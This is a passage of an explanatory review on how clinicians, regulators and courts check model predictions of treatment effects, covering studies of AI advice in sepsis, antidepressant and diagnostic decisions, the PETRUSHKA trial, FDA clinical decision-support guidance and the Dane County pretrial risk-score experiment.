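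Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion, or that the explanation was too basic to add anything. Several doctors commented that the listed characteristics made no physiological sense. This might have reflected a real fault or a pattern that doctors don't normally see. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so the study can't show whether the AI made doctors' treatment choices better or worse.

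Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they treated four patients. They chose cases in which the system's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done. Each clinician treated one patient without advice. For the other three, the advice came as text alone, with a chart of the patient's most important characteristics, or with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

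Participants fully agreed with the AI in about 42% of the decisions they made with advice, whichever form it took. Without advice, they chose the same treatment 33% of the time, a difference of about two decisions out of the 24 in each condition. Agreement with the choice that most senior doctors had made without advice fell from 63% to 50%, but few of the people who departed from that choice adopted the AI's full recommendation. The differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, the advice may have changed some decisions without persuading participants to follow it fully.

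Half of the participants "negotiated" with the advice. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or delay one treatment by a few hours. This may be sensible, but it makes the prediction harder to use because the AI Clinician estimates the value of a particular combination of treatments over a four-hour period. If a doctor gives the fluid now and postpones the vasopressor, the estimate for the recommended combination no longer applies to the patient's treatment.

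Seven participants never let the advice affect their decisions, two always accepted at least part of it, and three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. These three tended to follow the AI when they were unsure. Uncertainty is a good reason to seek advice, but an unsure doctor also has less knowledge to help her catch a mistake.

The clinicians did notice some odd recommendations. The system often recommended very small amounts of fluid, such as 75 millilitres over four hours, because of how its developers had divided doses into five levels. One participant compared such a dose to "sprinkling water on her". Participants also objected when the system recommended a vasopressor before fluids, which goes against the usual guidelines. However, some evidence suggests that giving vasopressors early can help, so the researchers could not say whether the clinicians had caught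 an error or rejected a good recommendation.

The chart of characteristics could not settle such disagreements, because it showed why the system had placed a patient in one of its 750 groups of similar patients but not why a treatment would help that group. One clinician could not see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice.

To count how often clinicians accept wrong advice, researchers need a standard for what is wrong. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked five experts on psychiatric drugs to rate 24 antidepressants for each of five imaginary patients. The researchers then asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug, sometimes with a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model. A third of the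 recommendations were wrong. For example, one patient had a history of heart disease, and the recommendation was venlafaxine, which guidelines advise against for people with that history. A clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug that the experts considered among the best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one.

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 |
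| Wrong, with an explanation that had no real content | 0.311 |
| Wrong, with relevant rules for prescribing | 0.327 |
| Wrong, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |

Correct advice did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, but wrong advice made them worse. The clinicians would have scored 0.667 on average by accepting every recommendation. They scored 0.356 across correct and wrong advice combined, almost exactly what they scored with no advice.

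The explanation that listed facts from the patient's history had the lowest score and was the only one that did significantly worse than no advice. The types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that this type is worse than the others. But it gives reason to doubt that a plausible list of facts helps clinicians reject bad advice.

These errors should also have been relatively easy to catch, because they contradicted expert opinion and, in the case of venlafaxine, published guidelines. A predicted benefit of 3 percentage points when the true benefit is 6 would be harder to catch, because it contradicts no guideline. However, the clinicians scored low even without advice, which suggests that they often disagreed with the five experts, and the study had no patient outcomes to show who was right.

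### Do readable models help people catch errors?

Participants in all these experiments saw advice or an explanation but did not read the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading a model helps, although its four experiments used apartment prices and a total of 3,800 laypeople.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York, most of them with help from a linear model based on characteristics such as floor area. The experiment varied whether the model used two characteristics or eight, and whether participants could see the weights. Every version predicted the same price for a given apartment, so only the presentation could explain differences in what people did.

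People who saw the weights of the two-characteristic model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely than people who saw the eight-characteristic model as a black box. The experiment also included two unusual apartments that the model priced much too high, one of which had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who could see the weights were worse at correcting these mistakes. A second experiment with lower prices had much the same result.

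The researchers suspect that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. This casts doubt on the view that a readable model helps people validate its predictions. A doctor studying the branches of a decision tree might similarly pay less attention to her patient.

However, the experiment tested whether people notice a bad prediction in a single case, while the doctors who questioned the asthma rule were reviewing a model before anyone used it. The apartment model's weights were also reasonable for typical apartments, so checking them would have revealed no problem. The results are therefore stronger evidence against showing the whole model with every prediction than against having experts read it before approval.

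### Evidence from diagnosis

Most research on how clinicians use AI advice concerns diagnosis. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, of which 36 were on diagnosis and only three on prescribing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used broader criteria and found 140 studies, including 88 on diagnosis and 26 on treatment decisions or planning. Only four of those 26 used patient outcomes to measure success.

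Researchers usually know the correct answer for a diagnosis, so they can count how many wrong suggestions clinicians accept. Jackson and colleagues found that wrong advice usually lowered clinicians' performance. Explanations of the AI's advice improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. When the AI was wrong, explanations made clinicians do worse in three studies, but in two they reduced trust in the wrong advice. Experts were less likely than other clinicians to follow wrong advice in the two studies that reported on this.

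Explanations may help more with diagnosis than with treatment effects. If a system highlights a suspected fracture, a radiologist can look at that part of the X-ray and check. An explanation can show a doctor that a drug's predicted benefit depends on the patient's age, but she can't check the benefit the same way, because she can't see how a patient who took the drug would have done without it.

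In a pilot study, clinicians missed some errors in AI recommendations even though they got immediate feedback. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 imaginary cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 11 cases. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points.

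The experts accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation, so they could to some extent tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

If clinicians made errors at these rates with a more accurate model, their objections could do more harm than good, because most would be mistaken. If 100 of 1,000 predictions were wrong, they would reject 50 of the wrong predictions and 148 of the correct ones. People would probably object less often to a system that was usually right, though they might then miss more of its errors. The participants were mostly nurses from an online panel, and the researchers did not set out to test their ability to diagnose.

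### Stated trust and behaviour

Many studies ask clinicians how much they trust a system instead of observing whether they follow it. Strong and colleagues found 57 studies that measured trust, and 41 of these relied mainly on participants' self-reports, which are a poor guide to behaviour.

| Study | What participants reported | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Vinas and colleagues, working drug | They rated the wrong labels 3.65 out of 5 for reliability | How often they gave the drug had no detectable link with this rating |
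| Nagendran and colleagues | They rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness | Those who found explanations more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | They found the advice more useful with a chart of the patient's characteristics | They agreed with it no more often |
| Jacobs and colleagues | People more familiar with machine learning found the advice more helpful | The most familiar chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, and the least familiar 34% |
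| Choudhury and colleagues | They trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones | They still accepted half of the wrong ones |

Some of these results have other possible explanations. Sivaraman and colleagues always showed the text-only advice before the charts, so participants may have found the later versions more useful partly because they had got used to the system. But despite their different designs, the studies all indicate that a hospital can't learn whether doctors catch errors by asking them whether they like the explanations.

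Warranted trust should fall when a model becomes less reliable. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants' trust ratings fell by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong. Researchers relying on a survey alone would have counted this as a success, but the drop matters to patients only if it leads someone to reject the advice or investigate further.

Surveys can also make a system look successful merely because people accept it. Strong and colleagues classed about 86% of the studies in their review as positive, but some studies counted user acceptance as a positive outcome, so accepting a wrong predicted effect would count in the system's favour.

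### Designs that help people catch errors

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model, then let them revise the estimate. This time, people who could see the weights were not significantly worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* gives two possible reasons. Participants may have noticed the unusual layout before the weights could distract them, or they may have stayed close to their own first estimate. Participants in the earlier experiments first had to guess the model's prediction, which may have drawn them towards it.

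Making a judgement before seeing the model's advice takes more time, and people may cling to that judgement when the model is right. Jackson and colleagues cite hospital trials in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their initial judgement, and patients' outcomes did not change. One study in their review found that clinicians and AI did better together when the advice came first. The best order may therefore depend on whether clinicians in a given setting are more likely to accept bad advice or to reject good advice.

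For a treatment effect, the doctor would also have to write down a figure for how much she expects the drug to help, perhaps from a published trial. If she only named the drug she would choose, her first judgement would probably be too vague to expose an error.

In the physicians' experiments with the made-up disease, deciding before seeing the label might have helped in another way. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, so they would have had no reason to treat one group more often. They would then have collected similar evidence about both groups, and the recoveries would no longer have seemed to confirm the labels.

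The fourth apartment experiment tested a warning that an apartment was unusual. With the warning, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes about as well as people who didn't see them. A doctor using an effect model could get a similar warning when overlap is poor for patients like hers. But Strong and colleagues report that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' workload and disrupted their work.

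Another option is to show how certain a prediction is. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which showing certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. This is a particular danger with predicted treatment effects, because a model trained on a million confounded records can give a very narrow interval around the wrong number. The interval usually accounts only for chance error.

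In another reviewed study, clinicians agreed with an AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it only described the situation. Descriptive wording may therefore make bad advice easier to reject, but it may also make good advice less influential.

The physicians who believed in the useless drug saw one result at a time and had to remember the rest. A running table of how many patients had healed with and without the drug might have helped them. However, a table of a hospital's own patients would be as confounded as its records unless the hospital had assigned the drug at random.

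For some treatments, a doctor can check the predicted effect with a quick test. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study mentioned gathering more information at the bedside. One said that if he and the AI disagreed about fluids, he would raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound. Raising the legs sends blood back towards the heart, so it briefly imitates a dose of fluid and shows how the patient responds. This comes close to observing an individual treatment effect, but it works only because the response is fast and reversible. It also measures the effect on circulation, which may differ from the effect on survival.

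## How are predicted treatment effects checked in medicine?

Developers of a model that predicts medical treatment effects can run most of their checks before any doctor sees a prediction, but they need doctors' help at nearly every step. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba et al., 2025) arranges these checks in sequence for models that learn from hospital records and applies them to a difficult decision in heart failure.

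Patients with acute heart failure retain fluid, which doctors remove with drugs called diuretics. If a patient's kidneys then begin to fail, the doctor has to decide whether to keep up the dose, which relieves the strain on the heart, or lower it, which may improve the kidneys' blood supply. Doctors have no clear guidelines for this decision.

### Can the records answer the question?

Gutman and colleagues first ask whether a model is feasible. They look for a single decision at a fixed moment, with few options, an outcome that doctors consider meaningful and no firm guidelines. The last condition helps preserve overlap, which means that similar patients received different treatments. If guidelines recommended a lower dose for every patient of a certain kind, the records would contain almost no such patients who kept the higher dose. If a project doesn't meet these conditions, its developers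 should redefine the question or abandon the project.

Expert review is harder without guidelines, though, because a doctor who doesn't know whether a lower dose would help a patient has no firm expectation to compare with a predicted effect. But she does know how she and her colleagues choose the dose, and much of the clinical review in this framework relies on that knowledge.

In the heart-failure study, the decision point was the first blood test showing that creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, had risen by more than 0.3 mg/dl since admission. Over the next 48 hours, doctors lowered the diuretic dose, kept it the same or raised it. Fixing the decision point limits the possible confounders to what doctors could have known by then and keeps variables measured after treatment out of the model.

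The researchers spent several months discussing the decision with clinicians and watched them treat patients. The hospital's electronic records contained every factor the clinicians mentioned, and the models used about 200 characteristics. This supports ignorability well, but clinicians can only report the reasons they are aware of. Gutman and colleagues note that developers should also consider unconscious influences.

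The researchers also admit that they defined the treatment poorly, because the study combined two different treatments, keeping a dose the same and raising it. The estimated effect therefore depends on how often doctors did each, and it could be wrong for a hospital where doctors raise the dose more often.

### Clinicians review a model of their own decisions

Before predicting any effects, the researchers trained a propensity model to predict which patients would keep or increase their dose. They used Shapley values to list the characteristics that mattered most to the model's predictions and asked clinicians whether the list made sense. The clinicians agreed that these characteristics were likely related to their decisions.

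A doctor can better judge a list of the variables a model adjusted for than a list of what drives its predicted effects. If she always considers how breathless a patient is when choosing a treatment, and none of the adjusted variables relates to breathlessness, she has found a possible hidden confounder. A variable missing from the list of what drives the effects may still be a confounder that the model adjusted for.

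The propensity model also showed where overlap was poor. An AUC of 1 would be ideal for an ordinary classifier, but in a propensity model it would suggest that doctors never treated similar patients differently. The researchers kept patients with scores between 0.21 and 0.9, which covered 461 of the 530 hospital stays in the test data. For patients outside this range, the system would make no recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor. Gutman and colleagues suggest asking clinicians whether they really do treat such patients the same way almost always.

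They then simulated outcomes for the real patients to test whether the full data set of 2,157 hospital stays was large enough to learn a useful rule. Most of the learned rules did better in these simulations than the doctors' actual choices. However, the simulated outcomes depended only on recorded characteristics, so the simulations tested the sample size and the software but not ignorability.

### Did the recommendations beat a simple rule?

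Gutman and colleagues next recommend checking the effect models themselves. They would discard models that predict outcomes very badly, but would not use accuracy in predicting outcomes to choose the best one. They would also compare the average predicted effect with any published estimate and look for the cause of a large difference.

Researchers can also check whether different effect models agree about the same patients. Gutman and colleagues consider disagreement a warning sign that the estimates may be invalid. In their study, the correlations between models were positive but small, which gave little reassurance. The predicted effects passed a calibration check, but that check used the same records and also assumed ignorability.

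The researchers then estimated how well patients would do if doctors followed each model's recommendations. They measured kidney recovery as

(creatinine at decision − final creatinine) / (creatinine at decision − creatinine at admission)

For example, if creatinine was 1.0 at admission, 1.5 at the decision and 1.2 at the last test within a week, recovery would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. The table shows the average for some of the rules, estimated on the test data with a doubly robust method.

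| Rule for choosing the dose | Estimated kidney recovery |
|---|---|
| Linear model (ridge regression) | 45.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 40.9% |
| Lower the dose for everybody | 37.6% |
| Causal forest | 28.8% |
| What doctors actually did | 22.1% |
| Bayesian trees (BART) | 20.2% |
| Keep or raise the dose for everybody | 13.4% |

The best models appeared to double kidney recovery compared with the doctors' choices, but lowering everyone's dose, which requires no model, did nearly as well. In 10,000 random resamples of the test data, the linear model did better than the doctors 9,972 times but better than this simple rule only 8,058 times. A second method estimated kidney recovery at 43.8% under the linear model and 41.6% under the simple rule. The study's evidence that doctors could protect the kidneys by lowering doses more often is therefore much stronger than its evidence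 that the models can identify whose dose to lower.

Doctors may have kept doses high to protect the heart. Lowering everybody's dose led to more estimated readmissions for heart failure within 30 days than current practice. The linear model did about as badly on this measure, although it had the best result for the kidneys. The XGBoost model had fewer estimated readmissions than current practice, so it may better balance the health of the heart and kidneys. This comparison is less certain because some patients may have died before they could be readmitted.

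The framework also lets the system withhold a recommendation when the effect could plausibly be zero or have the opposite sign. This rule, which allowed for a hidden confounder that changed the odds of treatment by up to about 11%, excluded another 139 patients. A fairly modest confounder could exceed that limit. In the earlier example where confounding halved a drug's apparent benefit, unrecorded severity raised the odds of treatment by 22%.

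Gutman and colleagues say that the ultimate test would be a clinical trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without the recommendations.

### Taking the effects from trials

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty if they have data from randomized trials of the treatments. The PATH statement (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity), which David Kent and colleagues published in 2020, gives guidance on predicting individual benefit from such data. One approach is to group the trial's patients by their risk of a bad outcome and report the absolute benefit in each group. Another is to use a model to look for characteristics that change the treatment's effect. Kent and colleagues are more cautious about the second approach, because a single trial can easily make a characteristic appear to change the effect when it doesn't. They recommend concentrating on characteristics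 with good prior evidence.

PETRUSHKA, a web tool that helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant, uses elements of both approaches. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe how it predicts a patient's symptoms after eight weeks:

symptoms on drug X = symptoms on fluoxetine + (effect of X compared with fluoxetine)

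The first term comes from the records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine, a common antidepressant. The second comes from 130 double-blind trials with about 40,000 participants, and it can vary with characteristics such as age and symptom severity. If a doctor compares two other drugs, the fluoxetine term cancels out, so confounding in the patient records can't distort the predicted difference in symptoms between those drugs. The developers still have to assume that the differences measured in trials apply to ordinary patients.

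The tool estimates a patient's chance of stopping each drug by combining their predicted risk of stopping fluoxetine with an odds ratio from published trials. Each drug's odds ratio is the same for every patient. If a drug's odds ratio were 0.8, a patient with a 20% chance of stopping fluoxetine would have a 16.7% chance of stopping that drug, and a patient with a 40% chance would have a 34.8% chance. The second patient's risk falls by more, but the tool ranks the drugs in the same order for both patients on this outcome.

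Much of the tool's personalization comes from asking patients which side effects they most want to avoid. The tool gives equal weight to symptoms, the chance of stopping treatment and side effects, and divides the side-effect weight according to the patient's answers. Doctors can exclude drugs that don't suit the patient's medical history or other medicines. The patient and doctor then see the three highest-ranked drugs, with dots showing how strongly each is recommended and the predicted chances of five side effects. The tool shows a drug's name only after they select it. This may stop them from choosing a familiar name out of habit, but it also means the doctor has to wait until then to compare the prediction with what she knows about the drug.

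The project's protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (2020), included plans to validate the prediction models on outside data. Ostinelli and colleagues report internal validation for the models in the tool. The model of symptoms on fluoxetine had an average error of 4.56 points on its depression scale. This error measures how well the model predicts outcomes, not how well the tool predicts differences between drugs.

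### A randomized trial of the tool

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial comparing PETRUSHKA with usual care in 540 adults with depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. The main analysis included 493 of them.

| | With PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
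| Stopped the drug within 8 weeks, for any reason | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Stopped it because of side effects | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) |
| Average self-rated depression at 24 weeks (0 to 27) | 7.1 | 9.2 |

The adjusted relative risk of stopping the drug was 0.62 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.88). The University of Oxford, in *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), called this the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool works in mental health.

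The evidence that patients became less depressed is weaker. The average scores at 24 weeks come from only 129 patients in each group, about half of those in the trial. Patients also knew whether they had used the tool, which could affect how they rated themselves. Psychiatric News reports in *Patients are more likely to continue antidepressants chosen by a decision support tool* that assessors who did not know which group patients were in found no significant difference in symptoms between the groups at eight or 24 weeks.

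The tool's benefit may also depend on who uses it. According to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), 16% of primary-care patients stopped their drug with PETRUSHKA, compared with 28% in usual care, but the trial found no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. Gregory Simon, who wrote an editorial on the trial, suggests that psychiatrists already know more about the newer drugs, or that their patients are more motivated to continue. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial had too few psychiatrists' patients to test them well or to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists. Subtracting the primary-care patients from the totals leaves 33 people. Five of the 15 with the tool stopped their drug, as did three of the 18 without it.

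A successful trial of a tool also doesn't prove that its individual predictions are right. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group most often got mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while those in usual care most often got sertraline, citalopram or fluoxetine. The first three drugs may be easier for most people to tolerate. If so, doctors could get some of the benefit by prescribing them more often, just as lowering everybody's diuretic dose did nearly as well as the heart-failure models. Or patients may have kept taking their drug because they were asked what mattered to them.

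Researchers could separate these explanations by adding two groups that have the same conversation about side effects. The third group would then receive a standard drug, and the fourth a ranking that ignored their individual characteristics. In ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation*, Andrea Cipriani says that identifying which component produces the benefit would take a much larger trial with a different design. He and his colleagues are planning a double-blind study to measure how much of the benefit comes from shared decision-making.

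The trial also compared everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who got usual care. This is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to adopt the tool, but it doesn't show whether patients did better when they and their doctors followed the ranking than when they overruled it, because people who overrule a ranking may differ in other ways.

### What clinicians ask for

Interviews can show what clinicians want to know before they rely on a model, but they are poor evidence that the model works. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying a model on invented patient records. The model used a patient's questionnaires to estimate the probability that each of four treatment programmes (for depression, panic disorder,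 social phobia and specific phobia) was the right one.

The psychologists liked seeing the model's uncertainty as a graph and seeing the evidence for and against each option. They found explanations easier to follow when the model grouped a patient's answers into scores like the ones they normally use. They were willing to rely on the model for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, provided it flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted continuing evidence about its performance.

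These requirements are sensible for a model that sorts patients by their condition, because psychologists make the same judgement in their own interviews and can compare the results. The model did not predict how much a programme would help. When a model predicts a treatment effect, an explanation that matches a clinician's usual reasoning might only show that the model and the clinician learned from the same confounded experience.

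Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, asked 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including four physicians, three pharmacists, nurses and social workers, to try a prototype. It displayed a low, medium or high risk that treatment would fail to control the virus and listed the characteristics behind the rating. The prototype was a mock-up with three fixed patient cases, so the study could not test whether participants would notice a wrong prediction.

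Participants used familiar measures, such as the amount of virus in the blood, to make sense of the ratings. But they said patients' social circumstances were central to their own assessments of risk. They also wanted predictions they could act on. A clinician choosing between a different drug, more frequent appointments and help with transport would need a model that predicts the effect of each.

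The social circumstances that participants emphasized would matter even more for an effect model. For example, unstable housing would be a hidden confounder if clinicians offered extra appointments mainly to patients with unstable housing and the records didn't mention it. A developer who hears such a comment in an interview should treat it as a sign of a possible confounder as well as a request for a better screen.

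### When American regulators leave the checking to doctors

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation helps to determine whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how it interprets the relevant law. The guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, is not binding. Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

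1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements from a device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals with recommendations and does not direct or replace their judgement.
4. It enables them to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

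For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for and what data it needs. They should explain in plain language how they built and validated it, describe the patients in the data, and report the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should point out relevant facts and any missing data. The FDA applies this advice to software of any complexity, so a black box could meet the criterion in principle.

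Some of the FDA's examples show where it draws the line.

| Software | Regulated as a device? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cancer drugs using clinical studies | No | Doctors get the full study reports and can see which studies best match the patient |
| Ranks depression treatments using clinical studies | Yes | Doctors get neither of these |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases | Yes | Doctors don't learn exactly which data it uses or which variables mattered most |
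| Detects sepsis or stroke and sounds an alarm | Yes | It gives a specific, time-critical output |

The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion no matter how much information it discloses, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review that information. The agency also says that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis would therefore probably count as a device.

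The diuretic models would be harder to classify. Doctors had 48 hours to decide, and the FDA's examples of unregulated software include a tool that uses daily blood tests to suggest fluids for hospital patients. However, when software estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin tests over 24 hours, the FDA treats those tests as a pattern. The diuretic models also used summaries of repeated blood tests, so they might fail the first criterion. PETRUSHKA raises a different problem, because software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device, and patients use PETRUSHKA with their doctors.

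#### Would the disclosures expose a wrong effect?

The hypothetical drug appeared to kill 12 patients in 100 because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. If the developer of a model for this drug followed the FDA's advice, the most useful disclosure would be the list of inputs. A doctor who saw that the list included age and blood pressure but not severity could suspect that this omission caused the error. The FDA also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information", and severity is material here.

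The validation results could be falsely reassuring, because the model could predict deaths accurately at other hospitals with the same confounding and still get the treatment effects wrong. In its general advice, the FDA asks for the results of validation studies, but it doesn't separately ask how patients came to get each treatment, or whether a study tested predicted outcomes or predicted effects.

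The software in the cancer example comes closer to what a doctor needs because it summarizes the strength of each study, including its size, whether it was randomized and what the comparison group received. A developer who relied on ordinary medical records could add how doctors chose the treatment, how many similar patients received each option, and how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the recommendation.

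Software that meets all four criteria needs no FDA review as a device, so the doctor's own review matters more. But clinicians often accepted wrong advice in the experiments with antidepressants and other treatments, and even with complete disclosure, few doctors have time to read several study reports during an appointment. Reviewers could read the reports once, before the hospital approves the software.

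The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. The developer of a treatment-effect model could give doctors two versions of the documentation, one omitting an important confounder from the list of inputs, and count how many notice the omission.

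## How are predictions checked in courts?

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to keep the defendant in jail until trial, demand cash bail, or release the defendant under supervision or without conditions. Many judges see a risk score first. The score usually predicts how likely a released defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, but the judge also needs to know how much each option would change those chances.

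Two defendants with the same score can differ greatly in how much supervision would help them. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing court if the judge releases him without conditions. The first tends to forget dates. The second remembers them but has no way to get to court, and supervision includes a lift to the hearing.

| Chance of missing court | No conditions | Text reminder | Supervision |
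|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets dates | 30% | 15% | 14% |
| Has no transport | 30% | 29% | 12% |

If only one supervision place is available, the court should give it to the defendant without transport and send the other defendant a text message. A judge who sees only the 30% prediction has no reason to treat them differently.

Courts can measure the effect of an intervention by experiment. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in 2020 that randomly assigned text reminders had reduced missed court dates in New York City by about a fifth. That is an average, so it doesn't show which defendants need a reminder and which need a ride to court.

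Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) measured the effects of detention beyond preventing missed court dates. They compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who happened to get strict judges with similar defendants who got lenient ones. Detention made people more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and less likely to have a formal job later. They found no net effect on future crime.

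### Four kinds of defendant

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, sort defendants by what would happen under each of two decisions, release without bail and cash bail:

- **Safe** defendants would avoid a new arrest either way.
- **Preventable** cases would face a new arrest only if released without bail.
- **Backlash** cases would face one only if the judge demanded cash.
- **Hopeless** cases would face one either way.

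A risk score gives the combined share of preventable cases, where cash bail would help, and hopeless cases, where it wouldn't. Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is. Even a perfect experiment wouldn't show the share of each type, just as a perfect drug trial wouldn't show how many patients the drug saves and how many it kills.

Imai and his co-authors show that a court can still compare the two decisions if it counts the costs in a certain way. Let Y₀ be 1 if a defendant would face a new arrest after release, and Y₁ be 1 if he would face one after cash bail. If a new arrest has a cost of 1, one version is

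cost of release = P(Y₀ = 1)

cost of cash bail = c + P(Y₁ = 1) + r · P(Y₀ = 0)

Here c is the loss from imposing bail on anyone, and r is an extra loss, which the researchers call regret, from imposing it on someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. Suppose that 20% of similar defendants would be arrested again after release and 12% after cash bail. If c is 0.05 and there is no regret, the expected loss is 0.20 for release and 0.17 for bail, so bail is better. If r is 0.05, the expected loss for bail rises to 0.21 and release is better. If bail lowered the rate only to 18%, release would be better even without regret. The risk score would be 20% in all three cases.

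This calculation needs only two rates because each loss depends on one potential outcome at a time. Imai and colleagues prove that losses must add up in this way for ignorability alone to be enough to estimate them. They offer a method for evaluating decisions, not a new score for courts to use.

### The Dane County trial

The best-known trial of a pretrial score tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive its scores. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. Because the PSA is interpretable, a defence lawyer can spot a conviction wrongly attributed to the defendant. But the PSA doesn't predict treatment effects, so inspecting it can't show whether a predicted effect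 is wrong.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only for even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as essentially random assignment. The judge had other information in every case, and by law had to consider factors such as the defendant's ties to the community.

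Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant without a deposit. The researchers counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for somebody who then misses court or commits an offence, and cash bail for somebody who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly.

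Random assignment offers a way around the missing outcomes. The table shows invented results for 1,000 defendants in each group.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, appears in court | 600 | 630 |
| Signature bond, misses court | 100 | 90 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each, N, would appear in court if released on a signature bond. The judge demanded cash from N − 600 of them without the score and N − 630 with it, so 30 fewer people faced unnecessary bail, whatever N is. With the score, those released also missed 10 fewer court dates, so the judge made 40 fewer errors in total.

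In the real trial, showing the judge the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. The researchers also did not find that seeing the score made the judge better at overruling it.

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA, which the trial did not test. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge demanded cash, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases. Despite this uncertainty, following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better.

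*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the interim analysis covers only one judge. Other judges might respond differently. A more basic limit is how the analysis defines an error. It counts cash bail as the right decision for anybody who would get into trouble on a signature bond, even if they would also get into trouble on cash bail. The analysis therefore tests whether the PSA helps a judge predict risk, but it can't show whether bail works. The trial is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of bail, because the judge demanded cash in about 25% of cases with or without the score.

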